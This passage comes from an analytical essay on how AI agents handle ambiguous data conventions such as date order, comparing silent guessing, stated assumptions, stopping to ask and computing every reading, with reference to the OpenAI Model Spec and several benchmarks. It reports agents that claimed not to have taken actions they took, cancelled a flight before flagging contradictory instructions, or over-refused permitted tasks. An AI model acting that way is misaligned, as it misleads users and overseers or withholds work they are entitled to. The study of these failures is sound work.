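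A wrong convention also affects results differently from scattered errors. Suppose a column has 1,000 weights. If each value had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 100 would be wrong, and errors in opposite directions would partly cancel in the average. If the agent instead has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong unit for the whole column, the expected number of wrong values is still 100, but either all the values are wrong or none are. Reading pounds as kilograms makes the average about 2.2 times its true value, and collecting more rows does not reduce the error.

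Defenders reasonably reply that an error affecting a whole column is easier to repair, because correcting one line of code fixes every row, provided the agent has kept the original values. Such an error may also be easier to notice when it involves units, since an average adult weight of 170 kilograms would look wrong. Misread dates are harder to notice because they look ordinary. Gorelli's example also shows that choosing a format separately for each value can be worse than using one throughout, because the column then mixes right and wrong values.

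The rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A silent guess saves the analyst from answering a question, but the loss may fall on a manager who cuts a budget or a supplier who gets paid late. Suppose guessing causes a total loss of 100, and the analyst would bear only 5% of it. The analyst would lose 5 by guessing and 20 by asking, so guessing looks better to the analyst despite the larger total loss. With these numbers, anyone who bears less than a fifth of the loss from guessing has a reason to prefer it. Excel's date conversions similarly saved typing for people who keep accounts, while geneticists lost gene names.

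Questions can also burden other people. In Wang and colleagues' model, a question about one task can delay the answer to another, and the person waiting may have no stake in the first. Defenders of guessing can therefore rightly say that, in principle, the agent should count the full loss, whoever bears it, and still guess when the rule favours guessing. However, somebody has to tell the agent about losses its user will never see. A developer who adjusts an agent in response to users' complaints will probably hear about unnecessary questions much more often than about a supplier being paid late.

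## Carrying on and stating the assumption

An agent that guesses can tell the user what it guessed. It finishes the table, reports sales of 500 in each of the first two quarters, and adds that it assumed the supplier's dates were month-first.

An agent that carries on and states its assumption gets the work done. Someone who leaves an agent to clean a file overnight would usually rather find a finished table with one doubtful column than an unanswered question. If the assumption is right, the user loses only the time it takes to read a few sentences.

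The user also still makes the decision, and may be better able to after seeing the result. A manager asked which date format a supplier uses may have no idea. But if the manager learns that sales were either flat or fell by more than half, depending on the format, they may remember that March was busy or decide to phone the supplier. A written assumption can also help people who never used the agent. A colleague who later uses the table to find overdue invoices can see that the dates are uncertain.

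Finally, an assumption is easier to undo if it was recorded. Singer and colleagues flagged the glucose values they had converted, which let them rerun their main models without those records. Without the flags, the converted values would have looked like any others.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out the rules OpenAI wants its models to follow and gives each one a level of authority. No instruction can override a root-level rule. A user or developer can override a user-level rule, but only explicitly, while context alone can be enough to override a guideline.

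The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes stating assumptions as a guideline. The model should first try to fill gaps from the context, files or the web. If still unsure, it should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Usually it should attempt the task and tell the user what information would improve the result. OpenAI suggests that the model state an assumption the user can correct instead of asking a trivial question.

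Most of the examples concern ambiguous requests. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that it can look up a different Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants" and nothing indicates which team they mean, guessing is a violation. The example closest to an ambiguous data value is a blurry photograph of a pill bottle. The model should ask for the name of the medicine, and replying that it looks like ibuprofen is a violation, even with the hedge "looks like".

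Under a second guideline, models should express uncertainty when doing so would or should influence what the user does. This criterion is close to the test for a material ambiguity. By default, models should use phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages.

The user-level rule against lying is firmer, and it covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. An agent seems to break this rule if it knows the quarterly totals depend on a guess but presents them as fact. It does not break the rule if it never noticed the choice, because it withheld nothing deliberately.

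The difference in authority matters when a developer asks for a table with no commentary. That request could implicitly override the guideline on stating assumptions. The argument that it also overrides the rule against lying is weaker, because the developer hasn't explicitly told the agent to hide anything. So the agent still has a reason to record the assumption somewhere.

OpenAI was strictest about actions. Two root-level rules in the 2025 version told agents to stay within a scope agreed with the user and to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date both rules to September 2025, after the release of ChatGPT Agent. Before an irreversible step, agents should consider backing up data, and they should also consider documenting what they did and explaining how to reverse it. If they remain uncertain, they should make reasonable assumptions that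 would be acceptable in every plausible scenario. By that standard, an agent could add a column of cleaned dates beside the original but not overwrite the only copy of the original dates.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the revised version of 29 October 2026, which centres on five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

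In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But the rule on side effects has moved from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but also reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that the move changes little, given what users could already do. Mowshowitz says the new version also tells the model to cover the possible interpretations of an ambiguous question, if possible. With the four invoices, that might mean giving both sets of quarterly totals.

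Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A reply is easier to check against a rule than against a virtue. But OpenAI's rules on assumptions also leave a lot to judgement, since the model has to decide which assumptions are important enough to mention.

These documents describe what developers want, and their models may behave differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation. It also points out that a model rarely has information about how people will later use its output. This is a good reason to record an assumption even when it doesn't affect the current question.

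### A disclosure the user can act on

A useful disclosure identifies the column and rows affected, the readings the agent considered, the evidence for each, the choice it made, the results that would change, and how to reverse the choice. For the four invoices, the agent might write:

> Could you check the date order? I read `invoice_date` as month-first, which gives sales of 500 in the first quarter and 500 in the second. If the supplier writes the day first, the totals are 700 and 300. The third quarter (400) and the year (1,400) are the same either way. The difference comes from row 1, an invoice for 200 dated 04/03/2026, which could mean 3 April or 4 March. The other three dates are ambiguous too, so this column isn't reliable for working out which invoices are overdue until you have checked. I chose month-first because about three-quarters of your suppliers write dates that way and because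 day-first would put an invoice on a Sunday, though month-first puts one on Good Friday. You could confirm the order with the supplier or from another of its invoices with a day number above 12. If it is day-first, you can switch by changing `DATE_ORDER` from `MDY` to `DMY` at the top of `clean.py` and running it again. The original dates are in `invoice_date_raw`.

The disclosure gives the alternative totals near the beginning, so a manager who stops after three sentences still learns that the fall in sales may be real. It also gives reasons instead of the 90% probability calculated earlier. A reader who knows that this supplier is based in Leeds can discount the other suppliers' habits, but couldn't tell from "90%" how much those habits had affected the figure.

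Compare a caveat of a more familiar kind:

> Some dates may be ambiguous and have been standardised using reasonable assumptions. Please verify all results before use.

This is true, but the user can't do much with it. It doesn't identify the column, the alternative reading or the totals that could be wrong, so the user would have to redo the cleaning to verify the results. The agent could have written the same words if it had read the dates day-first, so the user can't tell from them which reading it chose.

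Most assumptions do not need four paragraphs. When the neighbouring letters show which encoding was used, as in the French surnames, one line in a log is enough. Putting that line beside the warning about dates would be over-flagging.

### Where to put it

The agent's reply is the natural place to state a material assumption, because the user reads it along with the result. But people forward tables without the conversation that produced them, and programs load them without the reply. The other places to state an assumption have weaknesses too.

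| Place | Advantage | How the disclosure gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reply | The user sees it with the result | Someone forwards only the table |
| Notes or metadata in the file | They travel with the file | Someone saves the table as CSV, which has no standard place for them |
| A separate log | It has room for every assumption | Someone copies the table without the log |
| The column name, such as `invoice_date_assumed_mdy` | It survives most copying and conversion | Someone renames the column or reports only totals |
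| An extra column of flags | It marks individual rows | Someone reports only totals |

When a program adds up the invoices by quarter, the resulting table shows only quarters and amounts, without the dates or the agent's flags on individual rows. Its readers therefore need a note beside the totals that states the assumption.

In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a developer asks for some Python to be translated into JavaScript and wants only valid code in return. The translation depends on where the code will run. Instead of asking, the model should assume the Node.js environment and say so in a code comment. The comment keeps the code valid, and a programmer who opens the file will see it. However, the computer ignores comments when it runs the code, and some formats don't allow them at all, including JSON, which is commonly used to pass data between programs.

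If another program will read the output, the agent can put the disclosure in data fields. For the invoices, a record in JSON might look like this:

```json
{
  "column": "invoice_date",
  "rows": [1, 2, 3, 4],
  "original_values": "invoice_date_raw",
  "chosen": "MDY",
  "also_possible": ["DMY"],
  "confirmed": false,
  "q1_sales": {"MDY": 500, "DMY": 700},
  "q2_sales": {"MDY": 500, "DMY": 300}
}
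```

A reporting program could withhold quarterly sales while `confirmed` is false, or print both figures, but only if a programmer has written it to check that field. Otherwise the record is as easy to miss as a comment. The agent could make the assumption harder to miss by renaming the date column, since a program that reads `invoice_date` will probably fail when it can't find it. But then the disclosure stops the program, possibly in the middle of the night and with an error message that does not mention date order.

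The safest approach is to state a material assumption briefly in the reply, note it beside any affected total, and record it in full in a log. The table should also keep the original values beside the converted ones. Someone who sees 04/03/2026 next to 2026-04-03 can then work out what the agent did, even if every note is lost.

### Assumptions in a financial workbook

Financial analysts have their own conventions for recording assumptions, and a recent benchmark turns many of them into checks. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial workbook from inputs and instructions. The benchmark grades the workbooks against 129 criteria, 93 of which apply to every task.

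Several criteria concern disclosure. A workbook should keep its key assumptions in one place, separate inputs from calculations, and state units. Formulas should contain no hardcoded numbers, so that every calculation uses the same assumptions. If the task involves time, a single labelled date should drive all the periods and everything that depends on them, so an analyst can move the whole timeline by changing one cell.

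The same design would work for the four invoices. The workbook would keep the supplier's dates as text and have one cell labelled "Date order (assumed)". Each date formula would use that cell to determine which two digits were the month. The reader could see the assumption and test it without running code, because changing the cell from MDY to DMY would recalculate the quarterly totals. If the agent instead typed the converted dates into the sheet, the reader would have to correct each one by hand.

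A labelled assumption can also expose a convention built into the software. In one task, the agent has to value a company on 20 July 2027. Poeltl and colleagues warn that Excel's function for net present value (what future payments are worth today) would implicitly value the cash flows as of 31 December 2026, leaving out 201 days of growth. The result would still look reasonable. A reviewer who saw "valuation date: 20 July 2027" in the assumptions would at least have a date to check the formula against.

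The best agent passed only 16% of the tasks, but a pass required every final answer to be correct and nearly all the other criteria to be met, down to the alignment of numbers, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents disclose their assumptions. The benchmark also doesn't test unresolvable ambiguity. Poeltl and colleagues removed the ambiguities they found in the instructions and gave every agent house standards that fixed conventions, such as whether costs appear as negative numbers, to avoid penalising agents for conventions they could not infer. An agent could therefore meet every criterion on assumptions and still fail to notice that 04/03/2026 could mean 4 March or 3 April.

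Agents often built timelines that only worked for one fixed period, and nested formulas so deeply that they were hard to audit. A note stating an assumption would be much less useful in workbooks like these, because the reader could not easily change the assumption and see the effect.

### Unread, unfair or simply wrong

The most practical objection is that people do not read long lists of caveats. Suppose the agent lists 40 assumptions in column order, and the user reads five at random. The user has a one in eight chance of seeing the one about dates. If half the users who see it would catch a mistake, the disclosure catches one wrong guess in 16. In the earlier cost example, this raises the expected cost of guessing and disclosing from 52 to about 96, compared with 100 for a silent guess.

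OpenAI says that when the details are extensive, its models should summarise the key points first and offer a fuller record on request. It also worries that asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically. Frequent caveats could plausibly have a similar effect. The best response is therefore for the agent to rank its assumptions by how much they change the result and show the user only the material ones. This depends on the agent correctly judging which ones are material.

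Ranking helps only if people act on what they read, and the evidence for that is indirect. OpenAI's rules set a standard but don't measure how users respond to it. MBABench-2.0 relies mainly on a language model to judge whether a workbook is clear, so it doesn't show what a busy manager would notice. A person reading the output of Wu's system caught most of the silent failures, which is mildly encouraging, but that person was noticing faults, not responding to disclosures. A real case is less encouraging. Poeltl and colleagues cite Barclays' purchase of assets from Lehman Brothers in 2008, when an unclear spreadsheet led the bank to buy 179 more assets than it intended. In the earlier example, readers would have to catch 82% of wrong guesses for disclosure to beat asking a question. That seems demanding for any disclosure less prominent than the first lines of a reply.

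Disclosure can also shift blame to the user. If an agent states which date order it assumed, its developer could argue that the user accepted the risk of an error. This objection is fair when the caveat is vague, because the user is held responsible without being told enough to prevent the error. It is weaker when the agent explains what could go wrong and how to fix it. A wrong guess made silently would cause the same loss and give the user no chance to prevent it.

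But even a full disclosure may not reach everyone the assumption affects. A supplier who gets paid late because of a misread date never saw it, and the user may not know the answer any better than the agent. It therefore helps to say who could settle the question, as the example does by mentioning the supplier. An agent should also look for the answer itself, even if it plans to disclose its assumption. In the mouse study, Claude Code would have been honest if it had written "I assumed +1 means right," but it would have left the user to do reading that it had skipped.

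Stating an assumption does not make it more likely to be right. If the agent had no evidence about date order and picked one at random, guessing and disclosing would have an expected loss of 252 even if readers caught half the errors, compared with 20 for asking a user who could answer correctly. OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one, which in turn ranks above a confident wrong one. This ranking favours disclosing the assumption and answering when the agent is probably right, and not answering when it is probably wrong, but it does not specify how likely the agent must be to be right before it answers.

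Defenders of disclosure can reply that it is meant for work that someone can still correct. The manager can still have the quarterly report corrected before acting on it. But if a payment program reads the table as soon as the agent finishes and pays each supplier according to the invoice date, nobody can catch the error in time. Guessing and disclosing would then have an expected cost of 102, slightly more than guessing silently, because the agent would have written a warning nobody could use.

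## Stopping to ask, or leaving the data unchanged

When a payment program reads a table as soon as the agent finishes, the agent can prevent an error by holding the table back until somebody confirms how the supplier writes dates. The 200 invoice is dated either 4 March or 3 April, so a wrong guess could move its payment by 30 days, which would do much more harm than waiting until morning for an answer.

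A stopped job also gets noticed, because someone is expecting a table and asks why it hasn't arrived. If the job instead produces a plausible table with the wrong quarterly totals, nobody has a reason to ask. The manager sets a budget from the totals, and a colleague copies them into a forecast. Whoever finds the mistake can correct the date order in one line of code, but then has to trace every figure that depended on it.

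Stopping to ask depends less on other people paying attention than disclosure does, because nobody can act on a total the agent hasn't produced. It also depends less on the agent's foresight, because the agent doesn't have to estimate the harm a wrong date would do in every later use of the table.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, leans further towards stopping than OpenAI, whose guideline is usually to attempt the task and state the assumption. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes putting Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of assuming. Anthropic also warns that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. It wants Claude to look up what it can and to ask about preferences and intentions, which only the user can settle. The supplier's date order fits neither case, because the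 agent can't look it up and the user may not know it.

### Four ways to stop

The agent can ask one question and wait. For the four invoices, it might write:

> Does this supplier write 3 April 2026 as 04/03/2026 or 03/04/2026? First-quarter sales are 500 if it puts the month first and 700 if it puts the day first. If you don't know, any of its invoices dated after the 12th of a month will show which format it uses.

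The last sentence asks for evidence instead of an opinion. A user who would otherwise have replied "probably American" now has something to check.

Setting aside only the affected rows lets the rest of the work continue, but it can produce totals that are wrong under every reading. Without the 200 invoice, sales are 500 in the first quarter and 300 in the second. The true figures are either 500 and 500 or 700 and 300. The agent therefore has to withhold those two totals or mark them as incomplete, and only the third quarter's 400 is safe to report. Somebody also has to follow up on the rows in the separate file, or they will be missing, like the Covid-19 tests that Public Health England lost.

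In a large file, the rows an agent sets aside can follow a pattern. Suppose it removes every row with an ambiguous date from a merged ledger that no longer shows which supplier each row came from. The ambiguous dates cover 132 days of the year, or 36%, all in the first twelve days of a month. The clean table would have almost no sales from the start of any month, and hardly any rent payments, because rent is usually due then.

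A less drastic method is to keep the raw value and leave the parsed one blank. The invoice stays in the table with its amount, `invoice_date_raw` still holds 04/03/2026, and `invoice_date` is blank. The amounts still add up to 1,400, and a quarterly report should show 200 with no quarter. But if the reporting program drops rows with blank dates, the report will again show the misleading 500 and 300, this time with no sign that a row is missing.

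Ending the run is the most drastic option. It makes sense when choosing the wrong convention would spoil the whole output, as with a column of weights in an unknown unit, or when the next step is irreversible. If the agent stops, it should discard any partial output so that nobody mistakes it for the finished table.

### Parsers that refuse to guess

Some ordinary software already stops when a value is ambiguous. When clocks go back and an hour repeats, a local time in that hour could refer to either of two moments. PostgreSQL picks one, but pandas raises an error by default. TZInfo, a time-zone library for the programming language Ruby, also raises an error, called AmbiguousTime, unless the programmer has specified how to choose.

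Instead of letting pandas raise an error, a programmer can have it leave ambiguous times blank, infer them from the order of the rows, or use a list that marks which ones were in summer time. The documentation's examples use 28 October 2018, when clocks in central Europe went back from 03:00 to 02:00. If a log runs 02:00, 02:30, 02:00, 02:30, pandas can infer from the order that the first two entries came before the change and the last two came after. A log with entries at 01:20, 02:36 and 03:46 has only one entry in the repeated hour, and the order doesn't show whether it came before or after the change, so somebody has to supply that information.

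Pandas stops when an hour is ambiguous, but by default it reads 04/03/2026 as 3 April, even though misreading that date would cause an error of 30 days instead of one hour. Strictness seems to depend as much on what programmers can easily specify as on how much a mistake matters. A time-zone database lists every clock change, so a function can look up which hours repeat. No such list exists for units, and the number 170 alone doesn't show whether it is in pounds. A strict parser protects only against ambiguities that a programmer anticipated, but an agent might notice others, which is a good reason to let it stop.

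### Six actions and 126 runs

Fadlallah tested what happens when an agent is allowed to decline to repair a value. For each suspected problem, the agent chooses one of six actions, only two of which change the data.

| Action | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe repair | The error is clear and strong evidence supports the correction | Replacing a documented missing-value code with a blank |
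| Conditional repair | The correction is plausible but depends on a documented assumption | Converting a unit that the evidence strongly suggests but nothing states |
| Flag only | The value is suspicious, but the evidence is too weak to change it | A sudden spike |
| Preserve | The value is unusual but may be real | A rare clinical result |
| Human review | The case is high-risk, or the evidence leaves it unresolved | Sources that conflict |
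| Reject repair | A proposed correction lacks support | Replacing a value only because it is extreme |

The date on the 200 invoice belongs under human review. An agent that chose conditional repair instead would be guessing and disclosing.

Fadlallah compared seven configurations on three datasets: credit records, patient records and radiation readings. Each configuration ran three times on each original dataset and three times on copies with planted errors, for a total of 126 runs. One configuration was an ordinary program, with no language model, that profiled the data by checking types, gaps, duplicates and ranges. Another gave a language model only the column descriptions and up to ten sample rows. The other five gave the model progressively more help, starting with a profile of the data and then adding Python checks, reference documents, and a ranking of those documents with citation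 checks. The last also had a policy of repairing data only when the evidence was strong.

The profiling program detected the planted errors best, with an F1 score of 0.561. (F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors found, and 1 is perfect.) Among the configurations with a language model, the most cautious one scored highest, at 0.421. The model given only column descriptions and sample rows scored 0.013.

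The cautious configuration made no unsafe changes, but the rate of unsafe changes was already zero before Fadlallah added the caution. The cautious configuration also made no direct repairs on the planted errors. Fadlallah counts unsafe changes as a share of repairs, so a configuration that makes no direct repairs gets a perfect safety score.

Still, leaving the values alone was often sensible. On average, 77% of the profiling program's repairs targeted values that needed repair, but none contained the right replacement. Only the configuration that first added Python checks found any correct replacements, and it rarely did. An agent that can find errors but can't correct them should report them and leave the data unchanged.

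The study is weaker evidence about unresolvable ambiguity because its planted errors were problems such as blanks, wrong types, impossible values and duplicates, not valid entries with two possible readings. Every configuration with a language model used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, so stronger agents might detect far more. The cautious configuration took the most computing time, but nobody answered the cases it referred for human review, so the results don't include any benefit from an expert's answers.

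### Pairs of tasks, one to do and one to decline

An agent that always stops never makes a harmful change, so a fair test has to penalise unnecessary stops as well. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, with the two tasks in each pair differing in one detail. The agent has everything it needs for one task and should act, but for the other it should refuse or ask, for example because a request to send a patient's record doesn't name the patient, or because the user mentions a 2 pm meeting that the calendar lists at 3 pm. The agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25% on average.

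An agent that should stop must avoid the critical action and tell the user that it is stopping. Stopping silently counts as a failure because the user has nothing to act on, and this happened in 17.8% of the runs where the agent should have stopped. In another 2.6%, the agent took the action and then claimed it had not. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

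Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, handling 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but stopped correctly in only 59.1% of those that called for stopping. They did worst on conflicting evidence, with an average of 28% of pairs correct. That category is also the closest to the case of a column that shows signs of two date orders. But the benchmark covers unclear or risky requests, inadequate tools and contradictory records, not conventions for reading data. Developers have also released stronger models since.

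Some of the problems emerged only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the tool result that revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to act on what they have seen. This may overstate how much the agents noticed, because a model can receive a result without recognising what it implies.

Liu and colleagues told three models to check every request for ambiguity and never to guess missing details, which helped two of them and hurt the third. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 63% of pairs, up from 40%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by a similar amount. Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 51%. It stopped more reliably when it should, but its accuracy on tasks that called for action fell by 19.7 points. It declined 41% of those tasks, up from 19%. A company that adds such an instruction needs to measure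 unnecessary stops as well as missed ones.

### Empty offices and impatient users

An agent running overnight has nobody to ask, and if it stops all work to wait for an answer, the user may have nothing in the morning. The user loses much less if the agent blanks the doubtful dates and completes the rest. The agent can often ask earlier. Fadlallah's profiling program took less than a tenth of a second per run on the original data, so a similar check could find a column of ambiguous dates while the user is still at their desk.

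The user may not know the answer either, so the agent should accept "I don't know" instead of pressing for a guess. Asking the supplier may take days, which is another reason to stop only the work that depends on the answer.

Users may also lose patience. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, penalises unnecessary questions because using an agent that asks fifty per task is slower than doing the work by hand. Someone who has answered twenty pointless questions will look for a way to turn them off, and may then miss a useful one.

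Coding agents provide some indirect evidence of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40%. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. These prompts are requests for permission to act, not questions about what the data mean. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it. But someone watching an agent clean a data table would be unlikely to notice that it had swapped a day and month.

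### Fewer stops at better moments

An agent can interrupt the user less often by batching its questions. It reads the whole file, discards questions that don't affect the result, and asks the rest together. Claude Code's Plan Mode does something similar for actions. It presents the whole plan for approval before the agent starts, so the user is interrupted once rather than for each action. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may examine plans more carefully, but the gap could also arise because a plan contains many actions. If users objected to each action independently 3% of the time, they would find something to reject in 39% of plans with 16 actions.

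Storing answers saves more, because once somebody confirms that a supplier writes the day first, the agent can use that answer every month. If a question costs 20, as in the earlier example, and its answer serves twelve monthly files, it costs less than 2 per file, which is less than writing and reading a disclosure each time. The agent should record who gave the answer, when, and for which supplier. It should also check the answer against each new file, since a date such as 04/17/2026 would show that the supplier no longer puts the day first. A wrong answer is more dangerous once stored, because the agent will repeat the error every month.

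The agent can also work on a copy and halt only when it meets a material ambiguity before an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending a payment or overwriting the only original. These halts should be rare, since Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. But saving a table may look reversible to an agent that doesn't know a payment program will read it a minute later. An ambiguity that is harmless for the annual total can also matter later if the agent overwrites the original dates.

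Agents can't be trusted to apply this rule unaided. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models stopped correctly in 58.5% of cases where they would have changed something and 61.8% of cases where they would only have reported something, so they were not noticeably more careful when about to make a change. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of when models hand decisions to people, found that stating the penalties for errors and referrals in the prompt had no effect by itself. It is safer for the surrounding software to enforce the halt, for example by blocking payments while the `confirmed` field in the agent's record is false.

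Sometimes the agent can't get an answer. If the supplier has closed and its other invoices are gone, an agent that keeps waiting will never give the manager any quarterly figures, even though the file leaves only two possibilities for them.

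## Working out the result under every reading

If nobody knows which date format a supplier used, the agent can still calculate the quarterly totals under both possible formats and report both sets. The file doesn't support a more definite answer.

The argument for stopping there is that an agent that reported a single pair of totals would be claiming more than the data support. *On the Data Complexity of Consistent Query Answering* (2012) makes a similar complaint about data cleaning in general, which forces arbitrary choices because there are usually many ways to make an inconsistent database consistent. An agent that reports every result the data allow doesn't have to estimate which reading is likelier or how much harm a mistake would do, and it doesn't need anyone to be available to answer a question. Its report will include the correct totals as long as the correct convention is among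 those it tried.

Two possible results can also be enough to act on. If the manager only needs to know whether first-quarter sales reached 400, it doesn't matter which convention applies, because sales reached 400 under both.

### Possible worlds and certain answers

Database theorists have studied this approach since the 1970s, at first for missing values. Lipski (1979), in *On Semantic Issues Connected with Incomplete Information Databases*, formally defined what is now called a *certain answer*, one that does not depend on what the unknown data are. For ambiguous conventions, a certain answer is one that holds under every reading.

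Imieliński and Lipski (1984), in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, treat an incomplete table as standing for a set of complete ones, which theorists call *possible worlds*. In one of their examples, a table records that Smith, in London, supplies an unknown quantity of nails. Each possible quantity gives a different world. To answer a question, they apply it to every world and collect the results:

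f(X) = { f(r) : r ∈ X }

Here X is the set of possible tables, r is any one of them and f is the question. Smith certainly supplies nails, because that is true in every possible table, but the quantity is uncertain. For the four invoices, X contains two tables. The year's total of 1,400 and the third quarter's 400 are certain, but the first and second quarters are either 500 and 500 or 700 and 300.

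Imieliński and Lipski wanted a database to be safe, meaning it never yields a wrong conclusion, and complete, meaning it yields every valid conclusion its operations can express. Ordinary blanks make this difficult because they don't record how unknown values are related. For example, if a timetable has the same unknown teacher on Monday and Thursday, writing *x* in both cells records that it is one person, which two blanks cannot do.

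Date order is also a single unknown that affects many cells. Suppose the supplier sent a fifth invoice, for 200, dated 03/04/2026. Whichever convention is right, one of the two invoices for 200 falls in March and the other in April, so the first quarter comes to 700 and the second to 500 under both. An agent that tried both orders separately for each row would report that the first quarter could be 500, 700 or 900. (That would be the right answer for a merged file in which each row might follow its own convention.)

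Separate ranges lose information in the same way. Reporting "500 to 700" for the first quarter and "300 to 500" for the second would hide that the original four invoices total 1,000 across the two quarters under every reading. The agent should report the two quarterly totals in pairs, one pair for each reading.

*Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999) extended the idea to databases that contradict themselves. Suppose each invoice should have one amount, but one invoice number appears twice, with amounts of 200 and 250. A *repair* is a consistent database that differs from the original as little as possible, so here it drops one of the two rows. *Consistent query answering* returns only the answers that hold in every repair. Wijsen's tutorial (2022) treats each repair as a possible world. Totals often differ between repairs, so *Scalar aggregation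 in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and colleagues, 2003) gives the tightest lower and upper bounds, which for this invoice are 200 and 250.

### One study, 120 datasets

Scientists make similar choices when they prepare data. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed rerunning a study on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce, which they called a *multiverse analysis*. They demonstrated it on research by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius, who had asked whether fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and in women in relationships. Their first study, of 275 women, found that it did, with a p-value of 0.012. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.)

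One of the choices concerned an ambiguous data value. Some of the women had described their relationship status as "dating or involved with only one partner", and Durante's team had counted them as single. Steegen and colleagues thought the response could describe either single women or women in a relationship, so they also tried counting these women as in a relationship, and tried leaving them out. They combined these three options with alternatives for four other choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. That made 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, 60 of which were inconsistent. The other 120 each produced a dataset, and only 7 of these datasets gave a significant result.

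The data from a second study, of 502 women, could be processed into 210 datasets, 88 of which gave a significant result for religiosity. The study's effect on social attitudes was nearly always significant when women who gave the ambiguous response were counted as single, but not when they were counted as in a relationship. Steegen and colleagues recommend wording the response more precisely in future, so that researchers don't have to choose how to classify these women.

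Researchers still use the method, and *Multicurious* (Short and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to it. But its results need a different interpretation when the choices are conventions. Where to draw the line between fertile and infertile days is partly a matter of judgement, but a supplier wrote either the day or the month first, so one reading is correct. The finding does not have a 6% chance of being true just because 7 of 120 datasets gave a significant result. Steegen and colleagues suggest averaging the p-values as one possible summary, but averaging the two first-quarter totals would give 600, which is wrong under both conventions.

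### Testing whether an ambiguity is material

An agent can turn these ideas into a procedure:

1. Read all the available evidence, then list the conventions that remain possible for each column the computation uses.
2. Make each convention a setting in the cleaning script, so that a program can rerun it without the language model.
3. Run the requested computation under every combination of settings.
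4. If all the results agree, give the answer and put a line in the log. If they differ, find out which convention is responsible, then ask about it or disclose it along with the possible results.

The fourth step includes the *materiality test*. An ambiguity is material if changing the convention chosen for it, while holding the others fixed, can change the answer. The agent can see which assumptions change the result, so it doesn't have to judge which ones are important.

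*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) presents a system that works out the result of a database question under every reading when both the request and the data are ambiguous. In its example, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders add up to 100, and a fourth order is pending with no recorded amount. The user has not said whether pending orders count, and the missing amount could be 0 or 50.

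| | Missing amount is 0 | Missing amount is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders count | 100 | 150 |
| Only completed orders count | 100 | 100 |

AskWise asks about a choice only after it has found two runs that differ in that choice alone and give different answers. It stops when every remaining combination of choices gives the same answer. If the user says only completed orders count, the total is 100, and nobody has to look up the missing amount.

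Liang and colleagues tested AskWise on 120 sales tasks. Each task had one ambiguity in the request and three decisions about duplicate records, with two options each, which made 16 combinations. A simple program that ran one combination and returned its answer was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials. Asking about all four choices always led to the right answer, but 79% of the questions were irrelevant. AskWise was right every time and asked an average of 0.84 questions per trial, after running about 13 of the 16 combinations. Its perfect score reflects the test's design, in which the correct combination was always on the list and the simulated user always told the truth.

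Another version of AskWise kept running combinations until it could prove which question was best. It used 0.62 more runs per trial and asked 0.025 fewer questions, so it is worthwhile only if avoiding one question is worth about 25 extra runs. That is almost certainly true when each run is a query that takes milliseconds.

In *Probing Ambiguity*, Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method only to ambiguous requests. One agent proposes an interpretation, a second must look for a different one, and the system runs both. It drops one interpretation if the results match, and otherwise shows the user what each would return. For a request to show "$150 wellness programs and day spas", the user learns that there are two results if the price applies to both the programs and the spas, and six if it applies only to the programs. Choosing between these should be easier than answering a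 question about grammar, although Yin and colleagues did not test their questions on users. Their system took about 40 seconds per request, mostly because it called the language model several times in sequence.

*ACTS-SQL* (2026) describes an agent that uses the same idea to repair faulty database queries. The agent lists two or three meanings for each unclear term and explores each meaning in a separate branch.

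### Too many combinations

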